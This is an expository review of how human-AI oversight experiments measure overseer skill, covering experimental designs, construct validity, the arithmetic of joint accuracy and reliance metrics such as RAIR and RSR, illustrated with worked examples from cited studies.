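# Measurement validity in human-AI oversight experiments

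## What an oversight experiment tries to measure

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight of an AI system into monitoring, which means watching the system's operation and output for signs of trouble, and intervention, which covers correcting an output, halting a process or passing a case to someone else. An oversight experiment studies a small part of this work under controlled conditions. People, called overseers, check, correct or judge the output of an AI system, and the experimenter tests whether an aid, training or procedure makes them better at it. The usual score is joint accuracy, the share of final answers that are right when person and AI work together.

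Laws and AI developers both count on such review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube and colleagues describe that oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Under the Act, overseers should also stay aware of their tendency to rely too readily on the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites this provision alongside studies in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present and dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Microsoft Research's agent Magentic-UI, used in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), browses the web and runs code, and must get its user's approval before taking an action it cannot undo. An approval step does little good if the user cannot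 tell a good action from a bad one, and an experiment is the obvious way to find out whether the user can.

### Three designs

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, distinguish two ways of presenting advice. In the concurrent design, the advice appears with the problem. In one of their trials, the participant sees a photograph overlaid with visual noise and chooses among 16 categories, while the screen highlights the labels that the AI rates as likely. The participant gives a single answer and a confidence level. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a similar design to study how people check finished work. Their participants saw a question, Magentic-UI's answer and the record of its steps, and then answered yes or no to "Is this result correct?"

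Much everyday use of AI resembles a concurrent trial, since asking people for their own answer first takes time. But when a participant in such a trial agrees with the AI, researchers can't tell from the record whether the participant followed the advice or reached the same answer without it. Tejeda and colleagues therefore had to fit a statistical model that used answers from unaided trials to estimate what each person would have chosen alone.

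The sequential design closes that gap by collecting an answer before the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants a profile from US census data, with facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered and rated their confidence, saw a prediction with a short explanation from one or more AI advisors, and then answered again. The first answers give solo accuracy, the share of questions a person gets right without the AI. They also identify the disagreement trials, where the first answer differs from the AI's and researchers can see whether the participant changes their mind. In *A Survey of AI Reliance*, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) trace this design to older research on how people take advice. They add that some researchers count following the AI's answer,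 whether or not it is right, as reliance only on disagreement trials.

However, the sequential design, in which participants answer before they see the advice, may change the behaviour it records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists making an independent judgement before seeing the recommendation as a known remedy for over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice. Scores from this design therefore may not apply to a workplace where the advice comes first.

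In the remaining design, the overseer knows less than the AI. A judge must answer a multiple-choice question about a long story without having the full story. Two AI systems that have the full text argue for different answers, and the judge picks one after reading their arguments and the passages they quote. The experimenter has the answer key and can check the judge's choice against it. These debate experiments simulate situations where people must supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly.

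### From skill to comparison

All of these trials try to measure overseer skill, the ability to tell right AI output from wrong. Psychologists call such an attribute latent because nobody observes it directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) called this kind of attribute a construct, meaning one that researchers postulate in people and expect to be reflected in their performance. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that temperature once had a similar status. People first judged heat by feel, then found that a column of mercury rose and fell with the feeling but behaved more regularly, and eventually trusted the mercury more than their own sense of heat. Oversight research has no agreed measure of overseer skill yet. Eckhardt and colleagues found definitions and measures of reliance so inconsistent across studies that they called the state of the research "rather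 chaotic".

A claim about skill therefore depends on several steps of inference. Skill affects what the overseer does on a trial, a scoring rule converts that behaviour into a score, and the experimenter compares the scores of people who had an aid with those of people who did not.

Overseers do not always use the skill they have. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly, and the overseer must then have the authority and the means to act. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between skill and behaviour with an experiment in which 36 participants each built six small Python functions with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the automatic checks on two, and on the other two contained a silent defect, an error that passed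 the checks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. Task difficulty surely explains part of that, but these participants also rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught the defect, so how hard they checked varied even though their ability was the same.

Habits unrelated to skill also shape behaviour. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements and looked at cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer. People kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong, but they adopted the advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right. Much of the 80% therefore probably comes from reluctance to change one's mind rather than from skill.

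A score can misrepresent behaviour because of what the scoring rule counts. If the coding experiment had measured engagement by keyboard activity, it would have given lower scores to the more careful participants. Those who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Joint accuracy also hides differences in behaviour, because it gives the same credit for a right answer whether the overseer corrected the AI or copied it.

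A comparison between conditions can be invalid even when each person's score is sound. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The tasks themselves may explain the difference, because different tasks appeared at different points in the sequence and catch rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A failure may also sharpen people's attention, with the effect wearing off within one task. The difference remained after adjusting for each task's average (p = 0.020), but the group with the correct task in between had only six people. A comparison also assumes that equal skill would produce the same distribution of scores in both conditions, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance.

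### Validity, reliability and cause

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended quality. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases where there is no accepted measure of that quality to compare a new test against. The researcher must instead state a theory of the quality, derive predictions about how scores should behave, and test them. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, insisted that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. For example, if a radiologist and an AI system together reach the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, this joint accuracy may be excellent evidence of how often the pair is right but very poor evidence of how well the radiologist catches the AI's mistakes.

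Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, define reliability as stable and consistent results across repeated measurements. They distinguish it from validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers designed it to measure. The income task shows how a score can be reliable without being valid. Tsuchiya and Baba chose AI advisors that were each right on exactly 35 of the 50 test profiles. A participant who copied a single advisor on every profile would score 70%, and would score 70% again a week later, but the score would contain no information about whether that participant can tell good advice from bad.

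An experiment has causal validity if it can show whether the aid caused the difference between conditions. Random assignment is the standard way to make sure that the groups do not differ in some other systematic respect. An experiment can use a decent measure and still leave the cause unclear. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second. Whether someone finds and fixes a planted error is about as direct a sign of oversight as an experiment can offer, and Dissanayake and colleagues varied which tasks came in which round. But all participants saw their first-round results before the second round began. The improvement may come from that feedback or from practice with the interface, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two without a group that received no feedback. The reverse problem is just as common. An experiment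 with flawless random assignment can show that the aid changed the score without establishing what the score measures.

### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick named two threats to construct validity and thought that both are at work in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and misses part of the quality it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than that quality affects the score. His examples of irrelevant influences include guessing and response sets, which are habits of answering one way regardless of the question.

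Oversight experiments are prone to underrepresentation because their errors must be easy to plant and score. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks with proxy measures. In the coding experiment, participants readily identified faulty code when the automatic checks failed, but they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. If the experimenters had planted only visible failures, participants would have seemed to be capable overseers, because the test would not have measured whether they decide, unprompted, to look more closely at a plausible result. Asking participants how sure they were would not have fixed this, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects that they missed and gave a confidence rating for.

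The clearest example of irrelevant variance is the AI's accuracy. One form of assistance tested in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people suggestions from a model. The suggestions raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items where the model was right and by 5.3 points on items where it was wrong, though chance could explain the smaller gain (p = 0.213). Participants adopted 77% of the right suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones, so they distinguished between them only weakly. If those two gains stayed fixed, the aid would appear to raise accuracy by about 15 points with a model that is right on 80% of items and by about 10 points with one that is right on 40%, even though the overseers were equally skilled.

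What counts as irrelevant depends on how the researcher defines the construct, and Messick warned that the line is often disputed. Programming knowledge is an example. In the coding experiment, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If the score is meant to measure the ability to catch an agent's mistakes in code, then knowing Python is part of that ability and the trend supports the score's validity. If it is meant to measure a general habit of vigilance that should transfer to other kinds of work, the same knowledge contaminates the measure. Unless the experimenter says which is intended, readers can interpret the score either way.

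### When the score stays flat

In practice, these problems show up in null results, which are comparisons that find no statistically reliable difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface meant to help people check Magentic-UI's work. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant evidence. Twelve participants judged some outputs with this interface and others with a version of the ordinary one. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary interface and 77.1% with the new one.

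One interpretation is that the aid does not work, and the details lend this some support. Each participant judged four outputs per interface, two right and two wrong, so the percentages amount to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface. The two extra correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer right outputs. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface than with the old, at 4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

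The result may also mean that the score does not capture the aid's effect. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many simply did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this evened out performance between the interfaces. To that extent, the score reflected how well people search the web, which the interface would not change. The sample is also very small. The 95% confidence interval for the standardised effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so it is compatible with both a moderate harm and a large benefit.

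Cronbach and Meehl faced the same problem with personality tests. They wrote that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly. Here, the corresponding explanations are that accuracy reflected web searching, that the interface does not help people find errors, or that the study had too few participants. The accuracy figures are consistent with all three. To choose among them, a researcher needs independent evidence either that the aid improves people's judgement or that better judgement raises the score.

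## Why joint accuracy can stay flat when skill changes

Whether better judgement raises joint accuracy is partly a matter of arithmetic, which Berger and colleagues worked out for sequential experiments with two answer options. In these experiments, joint accuracy depends only on the person's solo accuracy (pH), the AI's own accuracy (pAI), and two rates that describe how the person responds when the AI contradicts them. The hit rate (HR) is the share of disagreement trials with right AI advice on which the person adopts the advice. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is the same share for disagreement trials with wrong AI advice. A perfect overseer would have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero.

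### The formula and its weights

Berger and colleagues assume that the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent, so the person is just as likely to be wrong on a question when the AI is wrong as when it is right. They also assume that people never change their mind when the AI agrees with them.

If both are right at first, which happens with probability pH·pAI, the final answer is right. If both are wrong, the final answer is wrong, because with two options they have picked the same wrong one. If the person is right and the AI wrong, the final answer is right only when the person rejects the advice. If the person is wrong and the AI right, it is right only when the person adopts the advice. Adding up the ways to end with a right answer gives

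joint accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR

The same formula is easier to read after some rearranging:

joint accuracy = pH + (1 − pH)pAI·HR − pH(1 − pAI)·FAR

So joint accuracy is solo accuracy, plus the mistakes that the AI's advice corrects, minus the right answers that it spoils. The hit rate is weighted by (1 − pH)pAI, which is how often the person is wrong and the AI is right. The false-alarm rate is weighted by pH(1 − pAI), which is how often the person is right and the AI is wrong. Neither weight depends on how the person uses the advice.

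The weights are equal when the person and the AI are equally accurate. As the AI improves, it gives wrong advice less often, and the weight on the false-alarm rate shrinks towards zero. For a person who is right 70% of the time when working alone, the weights change as follows.

| AI accuracy | Weight on HR | Weight on FAR | Gain in joint accuracy if FAR falls by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 5.6 points |
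| 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 4.2 points |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.8 points |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.4 points |
| 95% | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.7 points |
| 99% | 0.297 | 0.007 | 0.14 points |

Every row shows the same improvement in catching the AI's errors. An ordinary experiment might detect that improvement when the AI is 60% accurate, but it is almost impossible to detect when the AI is 99% accurate.

The weights differ considerably between two of the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Working alone, they were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. In the other, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. Their accuracy alone was 88%, and the AI's was 84%. According to the formula, a ten-point drop in the false-alarm rate would add 0.7 points to joint accuracy on the hotel reviews and 1.4 points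 on the book reviews. A ten-point rise in the hit rate would add 4.3 points on the hotel reviews and 1.0 point on the book reviews.

Across the ten datasets, correct advice contradicted the person in 21% of cases and incorrect advice did so in 13%. People already rejected 80% of that incorrect advice, so joint accuracy would have risen by less than 3 points if they had learned to reject all of it. It would have risen by about 14 points if they had learned to adopt all of the correct advice.

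### A worked example

Suppose a person is right on 70% of questions alone and an AI is right on 90%. When the AI contradicts them, the person adopts 60% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. In 1,000 trials, both are right at first on 630. On 70 trials only the person is right, and they keep their answer on 35. On 270 trials only the AI is right, and the person switches to its answer on 162. Both are wrong on the remaining 30. The total is 827 right answers, a joint accuracy of 82.7%.

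Now suppose that a training course teaches this person to recognise the AI's mistakes, and the false-alarm rate falls from 50% to 30%. They now accept 21 of the 70 wrong answers instead of 35. This is a large improvement in oversight, but joint accuracy rises by only 1.4 points, to 84.1%. If the course also makes the person slightly more sceptical of advice in general, so that the hit rate falls from 60% to about 54.8%, joint accuracy returns to 82.7%. An experimenter who looked only at joint accuracy would then report that the training did nothing, even though the person's ability to separate right from wrong advice, measured by the standard index d', had risen from 0.25 to about 0.65.

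The score can also rise without any skill. If someone accepts the same share, a, of right and wrong advice, the formula reduces to pH + a(pAI − pH), which in the example is 70% plus a fifth of a. A person who can't judge the advice and accepts 70.5% of it at random scores 84.1%, the same as the trained person before their scepticism grew. Someone who always copies the AI scores 90%, higher than either of them.

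In clinical data, doctors who respond better to an AI's advice can still fail a test of complementarity, which requires person and AI together to do better than either does alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) applied this test to seven sequential studies of doctors making diagnoses with AI advice. In one, doctors classified heartbeat patterns from electrocardiograms, and in another, they rated ulcerative colitis from endoscopies. The published counts imply that the electrocardiogram readers adopted 41% of the right advice that contradicted them and 14% of the wrong advice, while the colitis raters adopted 34% and 22%. The electrocardiogram readers therefore took more of the right advice and less of the wrong, but their final accuracy was 66%, below the AI's 70%, so their study failed the test. The colitis study passed, with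 a final accuracy of 84%, against 83% for the doctors alone and 80% for the AI.

Most of that contrast comes from where the two groups started. The electrocardiogram readers were right only 59% of the time alone, so they met a great deal of right advice that contradicted them, and every refusal cost a point. (The tasks differ too, and the AI's errors may have been easier to see in one than in the other, so the rates don't prove that one group had more skill.)

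For the same reason, I am cautious about Campagner and colleagues' explanation of the studies where the team failed to beat the AI.

They describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes doctors' willingness to correct it. But in the four studies that fell short of complementarity, the counts imply that doctors rejected between 85% and 91% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, a higher rate than in two of the three studies that achieved it. The four fell short because doctors adopted only 16% to 41% of the right advice. The problem looks more like a general reluctance to switch than a failure to catch errors, and joint accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

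### When there is no first answer

Concurrent experiments have no disagreement trials from which to compute a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out what researchers can still learn from joint accuracy in these experiments. They begin with adherence, A, the share of the AI's recommendations that the person's final answer matches. In a two-option task, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, so joint accuracy is the share of trials in which the person follows a right recommendation plus the share in which they override a wrong one.

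For a given adherence and AI accuracy, joint accuracy can fall anywhere within a range. Schoeffer and colleagues state the range in three cases, which combine into one line:

|A + pAI − 1| ≤ joint accuracy ≤ 1 − |A − pAI|

For a given rate of adherence, joint accuracy is highest when the person follows as many right recommendations and overrides as many wrong ones as possible. Someone who follows more recommendations than the AI gets right must follow some wrong ones, and someone who follows fewer must override some right ones. Joint accuracy is lowest when the person overrides as many right recommendations as possible. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person follows 70% of its recommendations, joint accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%.

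The same joint accuracy can also result from very different levels of adherence, which is a problem for oversight research. With the same 70%-accurate AI, a joint accuracy of 70% is compatible with any adherence from 40% to 100%. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong. Someone who follows all of them gets 70 right answers and catches no errors. A person can also get 70 right answers by following 40 of the right recommendations and overriding everything else, which catches all 30 errors but rejects 30 good recommendations.

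Reporting adherence alongside accuracy removes the ambiguity. Schoeffer and colleagues' equations imply that the share of decisions on which a person overrides a wrong recommendation is (joint accuracy + 1 − pAI − A)/2. This share is zero in the first case above and 30% in the second.

One example from the literature compares two hypothetical kinds of explanation for an AI's recommendations. At baseline, people follow half of the recommendations at random and are right half of the time. Both explanations raise joint accuracy to 60%. With the first, adherence falls to 30% and people catch every AI error. With the second, adherence rises to 90% and people catch none, because the few recommendations they override are all correct. If a study reported only joint accuracy, the two explanations would appear equally effective.

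Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that accuracy can rise with no skill at all. If a person cannot tell right from wrong recommendations, they follow the same share A of each, and their expected accuracy is

A·pAI + (1 − A)(1 − pAI) = (1 − pAI) + (2pAI − 1)A

If the AI is right more than half the time, 2pAI − 1 is positive, so expected accuracy rises linearly with adherence. With a 70%-accurate AI, raising adherence from 50% to 90% raises expected accuracy from 50% to 66%. Anything that made the AI look more authoritative could produce that gain. At full adherence, accuracy equals the AI's own, so only results above that level require some ability to tell good recommendations from bad.

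It is hard to improve on an AI that is already accurate. If the AI is 90% accurate, a person who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations cannot do better than it, however skilled they are. For any given share of recommendations followed, the best and worst possible choices of which ones to follow differ in accuracy by at most 20 percentage points with this AI, compared with up to 60 points when the AI is 70% accurate.

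To isolate skill, Schoeffer and colleagues propose an index, Q, that places a person's accuracy between the minimum (0) and maximum (1) possible at their level of adherence. They argue that AI accuracy does not influence Q, which would allow comparisons across studies. Their own formulas cast doubt on this. For a person who follows recommendations at random, expected Q is 1 minus the AI's accuracy when adherence exceeds that accuracy, and 1 minus adherence when adherence is moderate. In two experiments they re-analyse, Q was 0.29 and 0.22 in the first and 0.50 to 0.53 in the second, and they conclude that reliance was much better in the second. But part of that gap arises because participants in the first followed the AI so often that random choice would have produced a Q of about 0.33, compared with roughly 0.4 in the second.

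### Shared errors

The formula assumes independence for convenience, and it is often accurate enough. Berger and colleagues used it to predict whether people taking AI advice would do worse than a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree, and they were right in 37 of 41 comparisons. But people and AI systems often find the same cases hard, and shared errors make the score even less sensitive to skill.

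Let s be the share of trials on which person and AI are both wrong. The weight on the hit rate is then (1 − pH) − s, and the weight on the false-alarm rate is (1 − pAI) − s. Each additional point of shared error takes a point from both weights. It also lowers the ceiling, because someone who only ever switches on disagreement trials cannot score above 1 − s. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the link between s and the correlation ρ between the two sets of errors:

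s = (1 − pH)(1 − pAI) + ρ√(pH(1 − pH)·pAI(1 − pAI))

In the largest of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. Doctor and AI were both wrong in 13.0% of cases, compared with the 6.3% expected if their errors were independent, which implies an error correlation of about 0.36. Across the seven studies, the correlations implied by the counts range from roughly 0.01 to 0.37. Correlated errors are common but not universal, since errors were close to independent for X-rays and knee scans.

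In the worked example, a correlation of 0.36 raises the share of joint errors from 3% to about 8%. Joint accuracy falls only from 82.7% to 82.2%, but the weight on the false-alarm rate falls from 0.07 to about 0.02. The training course that cut false alarms by 20 points therefore adds 0.4 points to the score instead of 1.4. At a correlation of about 0.51, the weight reaches zero because the person makes every mistake the AI makes, so they never disagree with a wrong answer and have no occasion to reject one.

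The other assumption, that people never change their minds when the AI agrees, failed on 1 of 584 agreement trials with electrocardiograms but on 26 of 191 with X-rays. In the colorectal study, doctors who had agreed with a wrong AI still reached the right diagnosis in 245 of 1,371 cases. Berger and colleagues, who analyse what appear to be the same data, note that the second diagnosis came at least two weeks after the first and that an answer of "uncertain" counted as wrong. Some of these changes may therefore have been unrelated to the advice.

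Shared errors also appear in forecasting. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of social science experiments. These figures are not comparable with the clinical ones because they describe the size and direction of forecast errors. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which probably accounts for some of the 0.96. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to reason differently from people or to correct for their mistakes. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative, and the combined forecast in that case improved only slightly.

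They also show why a sensible person might make little use of an informative AI. Someone who knows exactly how good the AI is can benefit from any new information in its forecasts. Someone who doesn't know needs a rule that helps under every plausible level of AI quality. Under squared error and normally distributed errors, Byun and Wilder prove that adding some weight on the AI's forecast is guaranteed to help only if

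γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's own signal that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. When their errors overlap heavily and the person is already good, the condition fails and ignoring the AI is the safe choice. A flat joint score in such a task may reflect reasonable caution about an unfamiliar AI.

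Less cautious people face a different problem, correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent. If a person and an AI both rely on the same textbook rule, their agreement adds little evidence but feels like confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes two problems with such overlap: the AI contributes less new information, and the person counts the shared information twice.

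Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show mathematically that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. Suppose that a person is right 76% of the time alone, that 90% of the AI's evidence is evidence the person already has, and that the person adds the AI's evidence to their own without correcting for the overlap. By their formula, an AI that is right 59% of the time lowers joint accuracy to 75.4%, and one that is right 65% of the time lowers it to 75.1%. The effect is tiny and requires extreme overlap.

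Their data suggest that such overlap is rare, at least on exam-style questions. They analysed 315 workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The estimated overlap in evidence was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. Workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so the limited gains in that experiment came more from distrust than from double-counting.

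### If only the outcome matters

One objection is that joint accuracy measures what people care about. A patient wants the right diagnosis and doesn't care whether the doctor or the AI supplied it. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note that complementarity became popular partly because many applications depend on how well the person and the AI perform together.

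The objection is correct when the AI and the mix of cases are fixed and all errors are equally serious. The weights in the formula are then right. If wrong advice is rare, catching it contributes little, and a course that leaves joint accuracy flat because people catch more wrong advice but also reject more good advice has achieved nothing. The best policy may even be to check less. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI on 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the actual workers, and raised joint accuracy by 2.6 points. An organisation that only wanted right answers to those questions should prefer the rule.

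Oversight usually has a different purpose, though, because some errors do far more harm than others. In the worked example, the training course and the added scepticism left joint accuracy unchanged at 82.7%. But per 1,000 decisions, the wrong AI answers that got through fell from 65 to 51, while the right ones that the person needlessly rejected rose from 108 to 122. Suppose that letting a wrong answer through does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when an AI agent is about to delete files and stopping it would only mean a few minutes of extra work. The total harm then falls by 17%, from 758 units to 632. Plain joint accuracy misses this improvement because it gives all errors the same weight, but an experimenter can instead weight them by the harm they do.

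The AI may also change. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity describes past performance on cases with known answers, and that current definitions leave open whether it will last if the AI is updated or the cases change. They propose treating complementarity as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI form a reliable process, alongside other evidence, such as whether the process is stable under updates.

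In Kong and colleagues' experiment, joint accuracy depended strongly on which AI the workers used. It was 85.1% with GPT-4o and 79.5% with Llama, although workers treated the two systems' advice in much the same way. Differences in the AIs' capability accounted for about 93% of the difference in how much the workers gained.

Two people can have the same joint accuracy but differ in how well they judge advice. The trained person from the example adopts 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, while the person who accepts advice at random adopts 70.5% of all advice. By the formula, both score 84.1% with the 90%-accurate AI. If the AI meets unfamiliar cases and its accuracy drops to 60%, the trained person scores 72.4% and the other 63.0%, assuming that their solo accuracy and their responses to advice stay the same. If an update instead raises the AI's accuracy to 97%, the person who accepts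 advice at random scores higher, at 89.0% compared with 86.8%.

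## Scores based on accepting and rejecting AI advice

Researchers also score how people respond to advice, because joint accuracy does not show this. Most of these scores come from sequential experiments. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so a trial has eight possible outcomes. The table below gives the number of trials with each outcome, out of 1,000, for the person in the worked example before training (solo accuracy 70%, AI accuracy 90%, hit rate 60%, false-alarm rate 50%).

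| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Trials | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 30 | over-reliance | not scored | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 108 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
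| wrong | right | right | 162 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 35 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 35 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not scored | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 630 | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial reliance |

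### Three views of the same behaviour

The labels belong to three views of reliance that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) identifies in the research literature. Under the traditional view, only the advice and the final answer matter. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and everything else is appropriate reliance.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed the appropriateness view, which takes the person's first answer into account. It leaves out trials where the AI only confirmed that answer, because these cannot show whether the person relied on the AI. The dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Federico Cabitza and colleagues, sorts all eight sequences by whether the outcome was good or bad. It counts any switch to the AI's answer as "over-reliance", so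 a person who corrects a mistake by taking good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance".

The person in the table therefore over-relies on AI advice in 65 trials under the traditional view, 35 under the appropriateness view and 197 under the dominance view.

The first two counts differ by the 30 trials on which the person and the AI made the same mistake. A hospital should include these trials if it wants to know how many AI errors its doctors fail to catch, but an experimenter measuring how the advice affected the doctors should leave them out, because the doctors would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues add that it makes an ethical difference whether AI advice led someone into an error or the person lacked the competence to avoid it alone.

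### Simple rates and their failures

The next table applies the usual scores to three people with the same solo accuracy and the same AI: the person above, the same person after training has cut their false-alarm rate from 50% to 30%, and someone who always copies the AI. The last column shows how many of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used each score.

| Score | Formula | Before training | After training | Always copies | Studies |
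|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers matching the AI ÷ all trials | 85.7% | 84.3% | 100% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ disagreement trials | 57.9% | 53.8% | 100% | 8 |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 65% | 51% | 100% | 13 |
| Under-reliance rate | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 12% | 12% | 0% | 8 |
| Accuracy on disagreement trials | right final answers ÷ disagreement trials | 57.9% | 62.1% | 79.4% | 5 |
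| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | right advice adopted ÷ trials with a wrong first answer and right advice | 60% | 60% | 100% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept ÷ trials with a right first answer and wrong advice | 50% | 70% | 0% | 9 |

The agreement fraction includes agreement that existed before the advice arrived. In the example, the first answer already matches the AI's on 660 of 1,000 trials, so a person who never read the advice would score 66%. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from a study in which doctors judged endoscopy videos. The doctors' final answers matched the AI's in 81% of cases, but they had switched to its answer in only 7%.

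The switch fraction counts only changes of mind, but it treats good and bad ones alike. It falls by four points after the training, and would fall just as far if the person had instead rejected 14 more pieces of correct advice. Researchers also disagree about the denominator. Campagner and colleagues equate the switch fraction with their own score, which divides by all recommendations and would give 19.7% here instead of 57.9%.

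Over-reliance scores vary even more with the method of calculation. Eckhardt and colleagues found that some researchers count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, while others count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. In the example, the first method gives 65%. The second gives 50% when divided by the trials on which wrong advice contradicted the person, and 10% with the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, which divides by all trials on which the person and the AI disagreed.

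The traditional rates also change with solo accuracy, even if the person treats advice exactly as before. With two answer options, and if people never abandon an answer that the AI confirms,

over-reliance rate = (1 − pH) + pH·FAR

under-reliance rate = (1 − pH)(1 − HR)

If solo accuracy (pH) rises from 70% to 90% while HR and FAR stay the same, over-reliance falls from 65% to 55% and under-reliance from 12% to 4%. A course that taught people only the subject matter would therefore appear to have improved their oversight of AI.

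Accuracy on disagreement trials has much the same weakness as joint accuracy. The person who copies every AI answer gets the highest score in the table because the AI is right in 270 of the 340 disagreements. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same person would score 39%.

### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues designed RAIR and RSR to avoid these problems by scoring good and bad advice separately. RAIR is identical to the hit rate, because correct advice contradicts a person only if their first answer was wrong, and a correct final answer then means they adopted the advice.

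RSR equals 1 minus the false-alarm rate (FAR) when there are two answer options, because wrong advice then contradicts a person only if they were right. With more options, RSR and 1 − FAR can differ. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the RAIR and RSR formulas, participants chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. Suppose a patient has influenza, but the participant first says cold and the AI says dengue. The trial counts towards FAR because the participant disagreed with wrong advice, but RSR excludes it because the participant's first answer was wrong.

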